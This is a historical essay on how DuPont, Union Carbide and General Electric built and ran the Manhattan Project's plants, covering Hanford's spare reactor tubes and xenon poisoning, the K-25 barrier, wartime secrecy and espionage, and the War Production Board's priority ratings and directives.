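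The participants disagreed about whose idea this was. In the museum's *George Graves's Interview*, Graves, Greenewalt's deputy, said there was "some mythology" about it. As he remembered it, Chicago sent one more design change, which required extra tubes, after DuPont's chief engineer had said he would accept no more. DuPont made the change and then insisted on adding a 10 percent safety margin. In *Dale Babcock's Interview (1986)*, also from the museum, Babcock, a DuPont chemist, said that he and John Wheeler, a physicist who worked with the company, had urged the increase from 1,500 to 2,004 because small changes during construction kept reducing the margin. The blocks for the reactor's shield were nearly ready to ship, and drilling more holes in them would take about a week. The managers responsible for production were only half convinced, but they agreed.

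Physics Today's *Notes on Hanford reactor start up* instead credits Hood Worthington, another DuPont engineer, with a one-third margin that was normal practice in chemical plants. That margin fits the final number of tubes better than Graves's 10 percent. Colleagues, however, credited Graves, who demands "stuff to spare" in case the physicists had got it wrong in a verse quoted in the museum's *The Control Room*. Whoever first proposed the tubes, DuPont accepted a delay to get spare capacity. Gosling reports that some scientists complained at the time that the company was too cautious.

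The first Hanford reactor started its chain reaction on September 26, 1944. Operators held it at very low power and then raised it to 9 megawatts, less than 4 percent of the 250 megawatts it was built for. The reaction faded and stopped. Some hours later the reactor could run again, but the reaction faded again. The staff looked for leaks of water, helium and the safety system's boron solution, and found nothing that explained the problem.

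Wheeler worked out the cause from the timing. Fission produces iodine-135, which decays over several hours into xenon-135, and the xenon absorbs neutrons. When the reactor stops, the xenon decays with a half-life of about nine hours, and the reaction can start again. Babcock said that xenon-135 was about 70 times as likely to capture a neutron as any substance known before, and more than 20 times as likely as the reactor could tolerate by Wheeler's calculations. The two men had looked for this effect in the Oak Ridge reactor but found nothing, because its instruments were not calibrated for it. Babcock did not press the matter for fear of making enemies.

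The remedy was to load more uranium. With about 1,000 tubes filled in early October, the reactor ran at 10 to 15 megawatts. It reached 124 megawatts at the end of November. About 400 of the extra tubes still lacked water connections, which workers fitted in December. The reactor reached full power on February 4, 1945, with 2,002 tubes loaded. The second and third reactors started with more tubes filled and had much less trouble. The third reached full power in its first week.

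It is uncertain how much time the tubes saved. Physics Today suggests that without them the reactor might not have worked at all. Babcock, who was there, thought it would have run at a lower power and made perhaps 100 grams of plutonium a day instead of 250, with some improvement later as other impurities burned away. At those rates, ignoring losses in extraction, one reactor would have needed 60 days instead of 24 to make the roughly 6 kilograms in the Nagasaki bomb. Between May and August 1945 Hanford sent Los Alamos barely enough plutonium for the July test and the Nagasaki bomb, so even on Babcock's estimate the Nagasaki bomb would probably have come later.

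Nobody in the government had ordered the extra capacity. Groves wanted speed, and a narrower contract, or a contractor that did only what the physicists specified, would probably have produced a reactor with less margin. DuPont's methods did slow the work elsewhere. Fermi and the physicist Eugene Wigner thought the company machined parts with needless precision, and an outside adviser to Groves told it to look for places to relax its standards. But its engineers had spent years turning laboratory processes into factories, and they expected a new plant to perform worse than its designers calculated.

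### Union Carbide at Oak Ridge

Union Carbide's position was easier than DuPont's. It only had to run a plant that Kellex had designed, and none of its own money was at risk. A failure of the untested barriers would have embarrassed the company, but the plant could not have spread radioactive smoke across a region, as a Hanford reactor might have. Another subsidiary, the Union Mines Development Corporation, bought uranium ore in the United States. Its offices were at the company's New York headquarters, on the same floor as the Army office that coordinated uranium purchases.

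Carbide's main gains were a trained workforce and the country's only experience of running a plant like K-25, rather than its fee or the ore business. Unlike DuPont, it stayed on after the war. It took over Y-12 in 1947 and the Oak Ridge laboratory in 1948, and ran the Oak Ridge plants until 1984. It is harder to say whether its managers expected this in 1943. Carbide had no reputation as a profiteer to live down, so it had less reason than DuPont to refuse a fee or to avoid staying in the business.

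### General Electric takes over Hanford

General Electric had supplied electrical equipment for Y-12 without taking responsibility for a whole plant. It took on that responsibility because DuPont used its right to leave. Groves and Patterson, by then Secretary of War, appealed to Carpenter to stay, and Groves again invoked the national welfare. Carpenter agreed only to a short extension while Congress settled who would control atomic energy.

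Groves considered Monsanto, which was already running the Oak Ridge laboratory, but the company had too few qualified people. He preferred General Electric. Carpenter later remembered General Electric as "very anxious" to take over, but it bargained for months. It was busy returning to civilian production, worried about liability, and unsure what the new atomic energy law would require. Its president, Charles Wilson, accepted on May 28, 1946, on condition that the company could withdraw if, in its sole judgment, the new law was unacceptable. It also got full repayment of its costs and protection against liability, much as DuPont had.

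General Electric was taking on a worn plant at Hanford. By early 1946 the graphite in the reactors had swollen and was bending the tubes, according to the Department of Energy's *Postscript*, and engineers feared that all three reactors might become unusable. The Army shut one down in March and reduced the power of the others to make them last.

In return the government agreed to build and own a laboratory at Knolls, five miles from General Electric's home plant in Schenectady, New York, which the company would run and use for work on atomic power. General Electric made generators and turbines, so reactors that produced electricity were a likely future business, and the government was paying for the research. General Electric had also asked for wider patent rights during the war, while DuPont had refused them. General Electric took over Hanford in September 1946, and in 1951 it extended its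 contract for both Hanford and Knolls by five years, according to *Plutonium Production* (Physics Today, 1951).

### Patriotic service or a bargain

Accounts differ on whether these companies served the country in an emergency and asked for little, or traded their skill for knowledge, trained staff and a place in a new industry, all at public expense. Wigner suspected DuPont of wanting to monopolize the atomic field. The physicist Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, told him his charges were false.

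DuPont's behavior after the war supports Compton. A company that wanted a monopoly would hardly have refused the patents, and it would have stayed at Hanford when the government begged it to. DuPont did train hundreds of people in reactor work, and Greenewalt became its president in 1948. But it had little commercial use for its reactor experience after 1946, and the main result was that the Atomic Energy Commission asked it in 1950 to build a plant for the hydrogen bomb. DuPont again took one dollar plus its costs and gave up the patents, and Greenewalt wrote to the company's 122,000 stockholders that it had not wanted the job. The government was then pursuing three antitrust suits to break DuPont up, as Time pointed out, so the company's wartime service had won it little favor in Washington.

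The bargain reading fits General Electric better. The company took Hanford only when the deal included a laboratory in a field it wanted to enter, and it kept the right to withdraw. Wilson also said he had accepted because the country had to keep its lead in atomic energy. He need not have been lying, since a company can believe a task matters and still ask for good terms. There is too little evidence of Union Carbide's motives to say which reading fits it.

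Patriotism and the claim that Germany might build a bomb first explain why DuPont accepted a project that its own engineers thought would probably finish too late for the war. Self-interest explains the terms, above all the indemnity, because Carpenter thought an accident could destroy the company without it. The appeal to duty worked in December 1942 and again in 1950, when DuPont said the highest levels of government had told it that the new plant was vital. It failed in 1946, when the country was at peace and the contract allowed DuPont to leave.

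## Secrecy and coordination among the contractors

Most of DuPont's directors approved the plutonium plant without knowing its details. Most people who worked on the project also knew little about it, because the Army relied on compartmentation, telling each person or firm only what their task required.

Compartmentation limited what any one spy or careless talker could give away, but it also meant that only the government could see the whole project. A company that made pumps without knowing what gas they would carry could not warn anyone that the gas would eat through the seals.

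Secrecy in fission research began before the Army took over the work. In 1939, refugee physicists in the United States tried to persuade their colleagues to hold back papers on uranium fission, and by 1940 most had agreed. That June, the civilian committee in charge of military research adopted strict compartmentation and required security clearances for its employees, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history. The Army later extended these rules from laboratories to factories.

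### What people were told

The Manhattan District allowed employees only the classified information they needed for their jobs. They worked in small teams and could not inspect or discuss what other teams were doing. The District had plant blueprints broken up so that no one saw much of the design. Suppliers could not make and assemble a piece of equipment in the same place. Plant managers divided their orders for raw materials among several suppliers, so that none could guess the purpose from its own order. In correspondence, Los Alamos was called Site Y, plutonium was called 94 (its atomic number), and the physicist Arthur Compton was called A. H. Comas.

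Engineers and supervisors at Hanford knew what they had to do but not why, according to the *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*. Draftsmen and construction workers did not know the purpose of their work or even that it was urgent. At Y-12, officials gave workers a plausible but false account of the process and the product. Security officers could not explain to most employees why secrecy mattered, so they appealed to patriotism and loyalty to the men at the front.

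The District investigated employees before clearing them, most closely the scientists who had recently come from countries under Axis control. But it was short of scientists, so it weighed each risk against what the person could contribute. In June 1943 Boris Pash, an Army counterintelligence officer, reported that J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, might still have ties to the Communist Party. In July Groves ordered Oppenheimer's clearance anyway, calling him "absolutely essential to the project". Groves later said that finishing the bomb took precedence in every security decision.

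Eleven branch intelligence offices watched over the contractors. A security officer usually worked out of the area engineer's office, next to the people who supervised the companies' contracts. Inspectors checked how firms stored documents, and investigators reviewed the firms' recruiting, letters and the stock registration statements they filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Undercover agents held jobs in offices and plants. The District also investigated every fire, accident or breakdown without an obvious cause, including the failure of the Y-12 magnets. It never traced any sabotage to enemy agents. Someone drove nails through the power cables at K-25, but the evidence pointed to disgruntled employees.

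### The barrier for K-25

The barrier in the K-25 plant is the best example of how the government coordinated firms that it had deliberately kept apart. The barrier was a thin sheet of porous metal. At each stage of the plant, half of the uranium hexafluoride gas passed through it to the next stage up, and the other half returned to the stage below.

The holes had to be so small that molecules passed through one at a time, because gas flowing through larger holes carries both isotopes along together. They also had to stay open, but uranium hexafluoride corrodes many metals and reacts with moisture in the air to form solids, and either the corrosion or the solids could plug them. The sheet had to survive handling and constant pumping, and someone had to make 7.5 million square feet of it, or about 172 acres.

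No single organization could do all this. Columbia University did the basic research, Kellex bought the main equipment from 96 contractors, and Carbide would operate the plant. Researchers at Princeton, Bell Telephone Laboratories and Bakelite, a Union Carbide company, also worked on the barrier. Kellex had overall responsibility for the design, so the Army did not have to integrate the parts of the plant itself. But Kellex could not give orders to Columbia or Carbide, and the Army dealt with all three. Lieutenant Colonel James Stowers ran the K-25 work from the Woolworth Building in New York. According to the Nuclear Museum's *James C. Stowers's Interview*, he worked closely with Kellex, Union Carbide and the barrier's manufacturer. An area engineer administered the research at Columbia, and the Army had smaller offices in Decatur, Detroit and Milwaukee, according to the Manhattan District's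 history of the plant.

Early in 1943, Edward Adler and the interior decorator Edward Norris developed a promising nickel barrier at Columbia, and Groves ordered its mass production. Houdaille-Hershey, a maker of car parts, took the job on April 1 and began planning a factory in Decatur, Illinois. The barrier still did not work well enough. Hugh Taylor, a Princeton chemist who joined the effort, recalled in *Hugh Taylor's Interview*, from the oral history collection Voices of the Manhattan Project, that the older design showed no promising results.

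The Army's first response was to lower the enrichment target for K-25. The original plan called for 4,600 stages and a product that was 90 percent uranium-235, but in August 1943 the project's leaders settled for 36.6 percent. Each stage multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by roughly the same small factor, so the number of stages depends on the logarithm of the total increase. Reaching 90 percent means raising the ratio by a factor of about 1,250, while 36.6 percent requires a factor of only about 80. The logarithm of 80 is about 61 percent of the logarithm of 1,250, and the plant was built with 2,892 stages, or 63 percent of the original number.

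According to Gosling, this was part of a larger decision to double the capacity of Y-12, which could enrich the product further. Kellex could not have made that trade-off alone, because it was building only one of the two plants. Groves used the government's view across compartments to hedge against the failure of any single method.

In the fall of 1943 Kellex produced a better barrier, combining features of the Norris-Adler design with compressed nickel powder. Participants credited different people. Harold Urey, the Nobel Prize-winning chemist who led the Columbia research, said in *Harold Urey's Interview* that Foster Nix of Bell Laboratories had the right physical idea but not a good commercial method. Lauchlin Currie of Union Carbide, in *Lauchlin M. Currie's Interview*, credited the first practical idea to Frazier Groff of Bakelite. Currie was praising his own company, but the two accounts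 are compatible, since Nix could have found the principle and Groff a way to use it.

The new barrier left the Army with a half-built factory in Decatur for the old Norris-Adler barrier. Kellex wanted to strip the plant and convert it, because it preferred a delay to the risk that K-25 would not work at all. Urey objected that abandoning the old barrier would end any chance of producing uranium-235 by gaseous diffusion in time to shorten the war, according to the Nuclear Museum. Their disagreement depended on how likely the old barrier was to work, since the delay was worth accepting only if that barrier would probably fail.

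Groves chose the new design in January 1944, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Decatur, IL*. He had reason to keep K-25 going despite the delay, since Y-12 was in trouble, the plutonium plants were far from finished, and a good barrier might still put gaseous diffusion ahead. Houdaille-Hershey had to change its factory to suit the new design. The Army could redirect the company without owning it because the company had no other customer for the barrier.

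The switch came nine months after Houdaille-Hershey took the job, and Currie recalled that workers had already poured "plenty of concrete" at Decatur. Some of that time would have gone into building a factory whichever barrier was chosen, so the delay was probably shorter. According to the Nuclear Museum, K-25 was a third complete before Kellex had a suitable barrier. The plant began production in March 1945, fourteen months after Groves's decision, and supplied partly enriched uranium to Y-12 before the Hiroshima bomb. Urey's forecast was wrong, though only by a few months.

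Chrysler assembled the diffusers, the tanks that held the barrier, in Detroit. Its plating expert developed a corrosion-resistant nickel coating in two months, and the company sent a sample to Kellex. Several weeks later, laboratories confirmed that it would work. Chrysler then refitted a factory to plate the tanks, insert the barrier tubes and seal them, according to the Nuclear Museum. This followed the District's rule that firms should not make and assemble equipment in the same place. But the barrier depended on organizations sharing information, because Kellex could improve the Norris-Adler design only by knowing how it worked.

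### What secrecy cost

The best evidence that secrecy slowed the contractors is the 1943 Hanford memorandum, because the government accepted its contents. Its signatories wrote that extreme secrecy had "adversely affected speed, quality and assurance of performance" and would continue to do so. They did not estimate the size of the effect, but the complaint is plausible, since a draftsman who does not know what a part is for may not notice an error in its design.

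Groves, by contrast, called compartmentation "the very heart of security" and argued that it also made people more efficient by keeping them to their own jobs. According to the Nuclear Museum, no one could travel between sites without his permission. His efficiency argument is somewhat persuasive for scientists, who might otherwise have spent time on interesting problems that did not help finish the bomb. It is much weaker for construction workers, who had no research to distract them and did not know that their work was urgent.

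Scientists complained most about compartmentation. The physicist Leo Szilard told a congressional committee after the war that it had kept researchers from realizing they could make enough uranium-235 for bombs, and that without it, "We could have had it eighteen months earlier." But a National Academy of Sciences committee had recommended a vigorous program on uranium-235 in November 1941, so much of the delay Szilard described must have come before the Army took over. If he was right, the civilian committees that first adopted compartmentation were at least partly to blame. Szilard also said that important matters leaked through the compartments, which makes it harder to believe that compartmentation alone caused the eighteen-month delay.

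The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month because he thought the compartmentalization policy made a difficult job almost impossible. Others wanted looser rules rather than none. In December 1942 Compton proposed letting more senior people work across compartments. The following June, he, Groves and Oppenheimer agreed on what Chicago and Los Alamos could tell each other. They named the people who could exchange information and excluded subjects such as production reactors, weapons and schedules. Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to travel to Chicago to discuss the most sensitive questions. Oppenheimer soon worried that these channels were inadequate.

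Within Los Alamos, Oppenheimer insisted on weekly meetings where the leading scientists could discuss each other's problems. Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data* describes a memo in which Oppenheimer tried to find a middle way between the open exchange that most scientists wanted and Groves's rules. Groves accepted this exception inside the laboratory. In September 1945, the physicist James Franck said the Army had been right to be unrelenting, but that the policy had wasted talent and time.

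Secrecy also harmed the companies that rolled and machined uranium without being warned of its hazards. No estimate of the time lost to secrecy includes their workers' possible injuries.

### Congress pays without looking

Until 1944 the project drew on money that Congress had given the Army for engineering work. Congress did not know it was paying for a bomb. When the project's leaders estimated that they would need at least $600 million for the fiscal year beginning in July 1944, Roosevelt directed them to brief the leaders of both parties.

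On February 18 Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Bush and General George Marshall, the Army's Chief of Staff, briefed three House leaders, and in June Stimson and Bush briefed four senators. Seven of the 531 members of Congress now knew about the project officially, and they arranged for the money to pass without revealing its purpose. Most other members accepted their leaders' assurances.

Officials talked Representative Albert Engel of Michigan out of visiting Oak Ridge in 1943. In February 1945 he told the War Department that he had heard rumors of waste and wanted more information before he approved its next budget. Stimson and another member of the Appropriations Committee persuaded him not to object on the House floor, in return for a promise that he could visit some of the project's sites. In May he and four colleagues spent two days at Oak Ridge, with Groves and Nichols as their guides,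 and came back convinced that the government had spent the money well. By then the main plants were already running, so it was too late for them to stop the spending. The Senate sent no delegation until after Japan surrendered.

Censorship also made it hard for the press to report on the project. In June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters, who followed its code voluntarily, not to mention atomic energy, uranium or several related subjects. Later that year a *Washington Post* columnist reported that Truman's Senate committee was about to investigate a half-billion-dollar War Department project in Washington State. The censors got the story withdrawn before it spread widely.

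Gosling, in a history written for the Department of Energy, calls secrecy "a blessing in disguise" because it freed Groves from ordinary politics. Groves could count on money as long as the White House supported him. This freedom helped him in January 1944, when his barrier decision changed the purpose of a half-built factory and no member of Congress was in a position to ask why. But the same freedom would have protected a foolish decision just as well.

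### Leaks and spies

From September 1943 the District's security staff investigated more than 1,500 cases of loose talk or leaked information, according to the official history cited in the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*. They also handled about 100 suspected cases of espionage. Most of the leaks seem to have been accidents. In one case, investigators traced sermons about the energy in uranium-235 to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

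The most damaging spies worked for the Soviet Union, an ally. By early 1943 counterintelligence agents knew that employees of Ernest Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley were passing information to Soviet officials through American Communists. The laboratory dismissed the suspects, and the Army drafted some of them into harmless posts where it could watch them. Another Soviet agent had made contacts at the Chicago laboratory by early 1944 and obtained considerable technical information before the FBI found out in April.

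The Army did not discover the espionage at Los Alamos until after the war. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team there, gave the Soviets a substantial part of what he knew about the bomb. David Greenglass, an Army sergeant, also passed on information. The project's official history, written in 1944, wrongly concluded that prompt action had kept spies from passing on any substantial amount of information (Aftergood, 2014). The Army also found no evidence that the Axis powers had spied on the project, but that finding is less reassuring because the same investigators had missed Fuchs.

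Compartmentation could do little about Fuchs, because his work required him to know a great deal. Tighter rules inside Los Alamos might have limited what he could steal, but would also have limited the discussions Oppenheimer thought essential for solving the hardest problems. The District's rules worked best for people whose jobs required little knowledge and who had the least to give away.

### Whether direction required secrecy

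The government could direct firms without hiding its purpose from them. The OPM openly told aluminum producers to fill defense orders first, and the WPB publicly ended the manufacture of civilian cars. The Army also imposed secrecy on the scientists at Los Alamos, even though they had no commercial factories to redirect. Its leaders wanted to keep Germany from learning about the bomb and to surprise the enemy, and those reasons would have applied even if government employees had built everything.

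Secrecy gave the government more power over some contractors. A supplier that did not know what an order was for could not judge its importance or ask for more money because of it. DuPont had to rely on the Army's account of the German threat. Secrecy also let Groves change course without defending himself in public.

But the Army had to give up some of that advantage whenever it needed a firm's judgment. It could not get DuPont's opinion of the plutonium project, for example, without explaining the project to the company. Kellex could argue against Urey because it understood the barrier as well as he did. The government chose secrecy for military reasons, but it had to make exceptions to direct these firms effectively.

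## Priority ratings and production directives

Many companies that supplied the bomb project had no contract with the Manhattan District, only purchase orders from its contractors. The District directed these companies mainly through priority ratings, such as AA-3, which let a company fill an urgent war order without knowing what the product was for. When ratings failed, the District asked the WPB for directives, which were written instructions that overrode a named manufacturer's production schedule.

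The legal power came from an act of June 28, 1940, which let the President put Army and Navy orders ahead of private ones. Congress extended this power in May 1941 and again in the War Powers Acts of December 1941 and March 1942. Roosevelt delegated it to the WPB, which let the Army and Navy Munitions Board rate military contracts. Army and Navy purchasing officers applied the ratings.

### From the contract to the last supplier

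Under the Army and Navy Munitions Board's *Priorities Instructions* (1942), an officer filled in a certificate with the contractor's name, the contract number, the goods, the rating and a delivery date. The date had to be specific, and a certificate asking for delivery "at once" was invalid. If the contract was secret, the officer could write "Special" instead of describing the goods.

Suppose a pump maker received the certificate and needed valves. It copied the rating onto its purchase order for the valves, with a signed statement that it was following the rules, and sent a copy to an Army or Navy inspector. The valve maker could then put the same rating on its own order for steel, and so on down to the most remote supplier. The government therefore did not have to know in advance who would make the steel.

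Inspectors checked that the quantities and dates on these orders matched the original contract. A company could use the rating only for materials that would go into the finished product or replace stock it had used up. It needed a separate certificate to buy machine tools, which cut and shape metal.

A supplier had to accept a rated order even if this delayed customers with lower ratings or none. The War Production Board's *Amendment No. 3 to Priorities Regulation No. 1* (1942) let a company refuse an order for a product it did not usually sell if making it would require substantial changes to its factory or if the buyer could easily get it from a regular seller. A rating could therefore move an order up a company's queue, but the government needed a contract to bring a company into a new line of business, as it did with DuPont.

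When a company could not meet all its delivery dates, it had to fill higher-rated orders first. If two orders had the same rating, the one rated earlier came first. If goods for a highly rated customer were finished or would be within 15 days, the company normally could not divert them to a new order unless that order had the top rating, AAA, or the WPB specifically instructed it to. The company did not have to pay damages to customers whose orders it delayed to comply, which removed an obvious reason to resist.

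If a company broke the rules, the WPB could punish it by withdrawing its priority assistance or forbidding it to deal in a material. The first such order stopped all of a metal manufacturer's aluminum operations.

### Why ratings inflate

Suppose the valve maker can produce 50 valves a month and has orders from four customers, who each want 25 valves within a month. In the first case their ratings differ, and in the second all four have obtained AA-1.

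| Customer | Date of rated order | First case: rating | First case: place in queue | Second case: rating | Second case: place in queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck factory | May 1 | AA-4 | 4th | AA-1 | 1st |
| Oil refinery | May 3 | AA-3 | 3rd | AA-1 | 2nd |
| Landing-craft yard | May 10 | AA-1 | 1st | AA-1 | 3rd |
| Bomb plant | May 12 | AA-2 | 2nd | AA-1 | 4th |

In the first case, the landing-craft yard and the bomb plant get their valves on time. In the second, the truck factory and the refinery get theirs on time because they ordered earlier. The queue is then the same as if nobody had a rating, and the valve factory still makes only 50 valves a month.

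Each customer still has a good reason to ask for AA-1, because the rating puts it ahead of customers with lower ratings and keeps it from falling behind others that have AA-1. The government can restore the ranking by creating a higher rating for the landing craft, but then every customer has a reason to ask for the new rating.

In February 1942 the highest priority rating was AA, but in June the WPB added AAA and AA-1 at the top of the scale and converted existing AA ratings to AA-2. The government also gave blanket ratings to whole industries, including the makers of canning machinery and fire apparatus. In late 1941 a general order rated repair parts and operating supplies A-10, far down the scale. By August 1943 the Manhattan District could use AA-1 for some of these purchases, although the equipment for its new plants normally carried the lower AA-2X.

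The problem was already present in copper before the new ratings. The Office of Production Management's *Report on Allocations and Priorities of War Materials* (1942) found that 97.5 percent of the copper allocated in November 1941 had gone to orders rated A-1 to A-10. At that rate, only 44,000 of the 1.75 million tons expected in 1942 would be left for all other orders. This range included many grades, so the ratings still ranked orders against one another, but holding one no longer gave much assurance of getting copper. The agency concluded that ratings alone could not always control scarce materials and that it would have to assign specific amounts to specific uses.

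Officials could also weaken the system by using ratings to hurry individual orders. According to a 1943 U.S. Naval Institute article, ratings were meant to settle conflicts between programs, and many requests for special ratings in one field were usually a sign of a deeper problem, such as bad scheduling.

### The Manhattan District's ratings

The President supported the bomb project as the most urgent program in the country, but its official rating did not show this. According to the Manhattan District's history of its priorities program, the Army and Navy Munitions Board rated the project AA-3 on July 23, 1942. Most war construction had a similar rating, which helped hide the project's importance. AA-3 was also the best rating the District could have expected, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff reserved AA-1 and AA-2 for programs such as aircraft, landing craft, synthetic rubber and high-octane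 gasoline, and barred construction projects from using them.

Groves therefore asked for permission to use a higher rating on individual items. Nelson agreed on September 19, 1942, and a week later the Army authorized the District to assign AAA to anything it could not otherwise get in time. The WPB normally wanted a detailed justification for each AAA rating, which would have meant explaining the project. Instead, the District's liaison officer in Washington could issue the ratings on his own authority, a power no other program had, but had to report each one within 24 hours.

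The District tried to keep its own people from abusing priority ratings. An officer who wanted a higher rating had to list the other suppliers he had tried, the orders the rating would delay, and how long each delay would be. In October 1942 Colonel Marshall told his area engineers not to ask for a higher rating for a whole engine if only a bolt needed one.

The authority did not cover AA-1 or AA-2 ratings, which caused trouble early in 1943, when the District was negotiating with General Electric for about $5 million worth of equipment. More than 80 percent of the orders at the five plants involved already had AA-1 ratings. Groves wrote on February 7 that with an AA-3 rating the company could not even schedule delivery. This was probably because an AA-3 order had to wait behind every AA-1 order, including those that arrived later, so nobody could predict when it would be filled. An AA-1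 order would have had a fairly secure place in the queue, since only AAA orders could pass it.

Groves thought AA-1 would be enough for the General Electric order and for at least $20 million of other orders he expected to place within four months. Without it, he had to use AAA on a large part of the General Electric order, which disrupted other customers more than necessary. Five days later the Army let the District assign AA-1 and AA-2X to individual items, on condition that it always use the lowest rating that would work.

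The project's general rating rose to AA-2X in March 1943 and to AA-1 in July 1944. These increases helped less than they appear to have, because other construction projects' ratings were also rising. The District's history refers to a "gradual inflation of priorities" throughout the war.

Between October 1942 and March 1946, the District issued more than $77 million worth of AAA certificates. The history gives the average as $2.2 million a month, but $77 million over 42 months is about $1.8 million a month. Either way, AAA certificates covered only about 4 percent of the project's cost. From October 1944 to February 1945, the District accounted for $9 million of AAA ratings, or 41 percent of the national total. The rest of the Army had $5 million, and the Navy and all other programs together had $8 million.

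The program's 41 percent share was of a national total of only $22 million for those five months, about a tenth of what the country spent on defense in a single day. The AAA rating probably stayed effective because officials used it so rarely. If the District had put AAA on everything it bought, its orders would have competed with one another for priority, as some did at certain suppliers.

### Frozen schedules and directives

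Even sparing use of high ratings could disrupt a factory. If a company had set up its machines for one product and a higher-rated order arrived for another, it might have to stop and set them up again. But the rules did not require a company to interrupt a production schedule within 15 days of receiving a rated order, and one that worked to a fixed monthly schedule could often wait up to 40 days.

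In February 1943 the WPB went further and began to freeze the schedules for certain critical items. It approved some delivery dates when buyers applied for permission to purchase, and at some critical plants it froze orders in the sequence they had arrived. Ratings could not change a frozen schedule. This let factories produce more, but a customer with an urgent new order could no longer move up the schedule by obtaining a better rating.

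The WPB issued a directive when it needed to change a frozen schedule. The District obtained several thousand scheduling and diversion directives before the WPB closed in November 1945, and was the largest single beneficiary of directives in the war effort. The WPB's Steel Division also issued about 1,200 "Series 5" directives solely for the District. These were the highest-ranking instructions a steel mill could receive. One, in April 1945, required Carnegie-Illinois Steel to ship 98 tons of steel bars to Allis-Chalmers ahead of everything except other Series 5 orders for the same product.

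Some directives covered small orders. In January 1945 the WPB ordered a manufacturer of industrial trucks to send the District one truck from its February schedule that it had promised to a West Virginia paper company, which would get the District's March truck instead. Another directive set monthly delivery dates for 11,900 brass valves that Kellex had ordered from Imperial Brass in Chicago. Imperial had to meet those dates even if this delayed its other contracts, but it could not delay District orders already on schedule.

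Imperial Brass could have used a rating to hurry its own suppliers, but it could not use the directive that way. If suppliers caused a delay, the government had to deal with each of them separately. A directive was more precise than a rating, but to use one, officials had to know which factory was causing the delay and what else that factory was making.

The District set up an office next to the WPB's Special Ratings Division in April 1943, and more than a thousand overriding directives went through that division alone. Most requests took a few hours. Some conflicts with other major programs took much longer, and in May 1944 the Army Service Forces agreed to a faster procedure. If Groves or his liaison officer declared a request an emergency, Army representatives at the WPB had to seek approval within 24 hours. If they failed, they had to appeal to a higher authority and try to win within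 another 24 hours.

Directives could also settle conflicts in advance. In September 1944 the WPB ordered the Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that supplied Hanford's electricity, to serve Hanford before any other customer in an emergency, even if its contracts required otherwise. Bonneville never had to use the order.

### When the queue was not the problem

Allis-Chalmers made blowers and electrical equipment for K-25 at its government-owned Hawley plant. Production was badly behind in July 1943 and again in March 1944, and the company blamed conflicts between the District's orders and those of other customers. The WPB froze schedules for 810 blowers and for 120 transformer reactors (electrical components, not nuclear reactors) a month. In April 1944 the equipment also received AAA ratings worth about $9.8 million, roughly an eighth of all the AAA ratings the District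 issued.

In July Allis-Chalmers was still going to miss the schedule, and an overriding directive did not help enough. Late that month, representatives of the company, the District, the WPB, the Navy and the Maritime Commission met in Milwaukee. They concluded that the Hawley plant needed about 300 more machinists, who would have to come from the company's main plant. On August 4 the WPB issued a directive to move them. It also scheduled the remaining 4,880 blowers through March 1945, the month K-25 began production.

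The ratings had failed because Hawley was short of skilled workers. Its machinists were already working entirely on the blowers, so a higher rating could not displace any other work there. The government could solve the problem only by deciding which of the company's other products would lose workers. The Navy and the Maritime Commission were at the meeting because they had an interest in that decision.

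A top rating also failed at Thordarson Electric in Chicago, but there the problem was that too many orders had the same rating. Nearly every part of the project bought transformers and similar components from Thordarson, whose quality no other American company could match. By the spring of 1944 it had more than 100 AAA orders from the District's contractors, and each contractor and area officer insisted that his own job was the most important in the war. The WPB division supervising Thordarson didn't know about the AAA ratings because it had not issued them.

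Ratings had inflated as in the made-up order book, but here a single customer had caused it. No rating above AAA existed, so the District had to rank its own orders. For about a year it scheduled nearly everything Thordarson made, and it sometimes let other programs have part of the output after investigating their requests.

Valves were in short supply at Duriron, in Dayton, Ohio. In the summer of 1944 the District reserved about 95 percent of the company's capacity for machining alloy steel and much of its foundry capacity. A District representative stayed in the plant until July 1945, helping to schedule the work, find materials and workers, and arrange draft deferments. The District also met with the company, the WPB and the armed services to settle conflicts with the production of high-octane gasoline, rayon tire cord and chemicals for heavy ammunition.

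The District also kept a representative for eight months at Fulton Sylphon in Knoxville, one of the main producers of metal bellows, because the District's orders had tied up the entire industry. At Leeds & Northrup in Philadelphia, where the District took a large share of production, the company gave the job to one of its own senior executives, E. B. Estabrook. After the Army cleared him, he coordinated the District's orders, labor and priorities.

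These companies kept their owners, and Estabrook remained a company employee. But at Thordarson and Duriron the District had taken over most of the decisions about what to make next and for whom. It didn't need to buy the factories because the products already existed and the companies knew how to make them. A priority rating helped only if an order was too far back in the queue, so it was useful to have representatives who could see whether a factory lacked orders, metal or machinists.

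Sometimes the quickest way to get equipment was to find existing tools instead of waiting for new ones. Early in 1944 Los Alamos needed 70 machine tools, and manufacturers quoted delivery times of four to six months. The WPB could have diverted tools from other programs, but the District learned that the government was canceling aircraft contracts at the Brewster Aeronautical plant on Long Island. It stationed an officer there to keep other agencies from removing the tools it wanted, kept Army trucks ready while it negotiated with the Navy, and got all 70. Over the whole project, the District acquired about 4,000 used tools and 5,000 new ones.

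Secrecy created another problem, because officials who did not know which firms supplied the project could not protect them. During a severe gas shortage in the winter of 1944–45, the WPB ranked factories to decide whose supply to cut first. The District found that several of its essential suppliers, including Duriron and Corning Glass Works, had been ranked too low, and it had to arrange immediate inspections to correct the rankings.

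### Speed and disruption

The District's priority clearly saved time. Without a higher rating it could not have obtained a delivery date from General Electric, and late delivery of the blowers would probably have delayed K-25. In its own history, the District made the stronger claim that the project could not have succeeded without its priority. This is plausible, because nearly every component of the plants competed with some other war program for the same machines and workers. But the District had an interest in defending the privileges it had received.

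The history acknowledges that the project's last-minute orders tended to upset production and delay other important programs, and that the WPB and the Army Service Forces constantly complained about this. It attributes the rush partly to the project doing research, construction and production all at once. Engineers could not order a part months ahead if its design was still changing.

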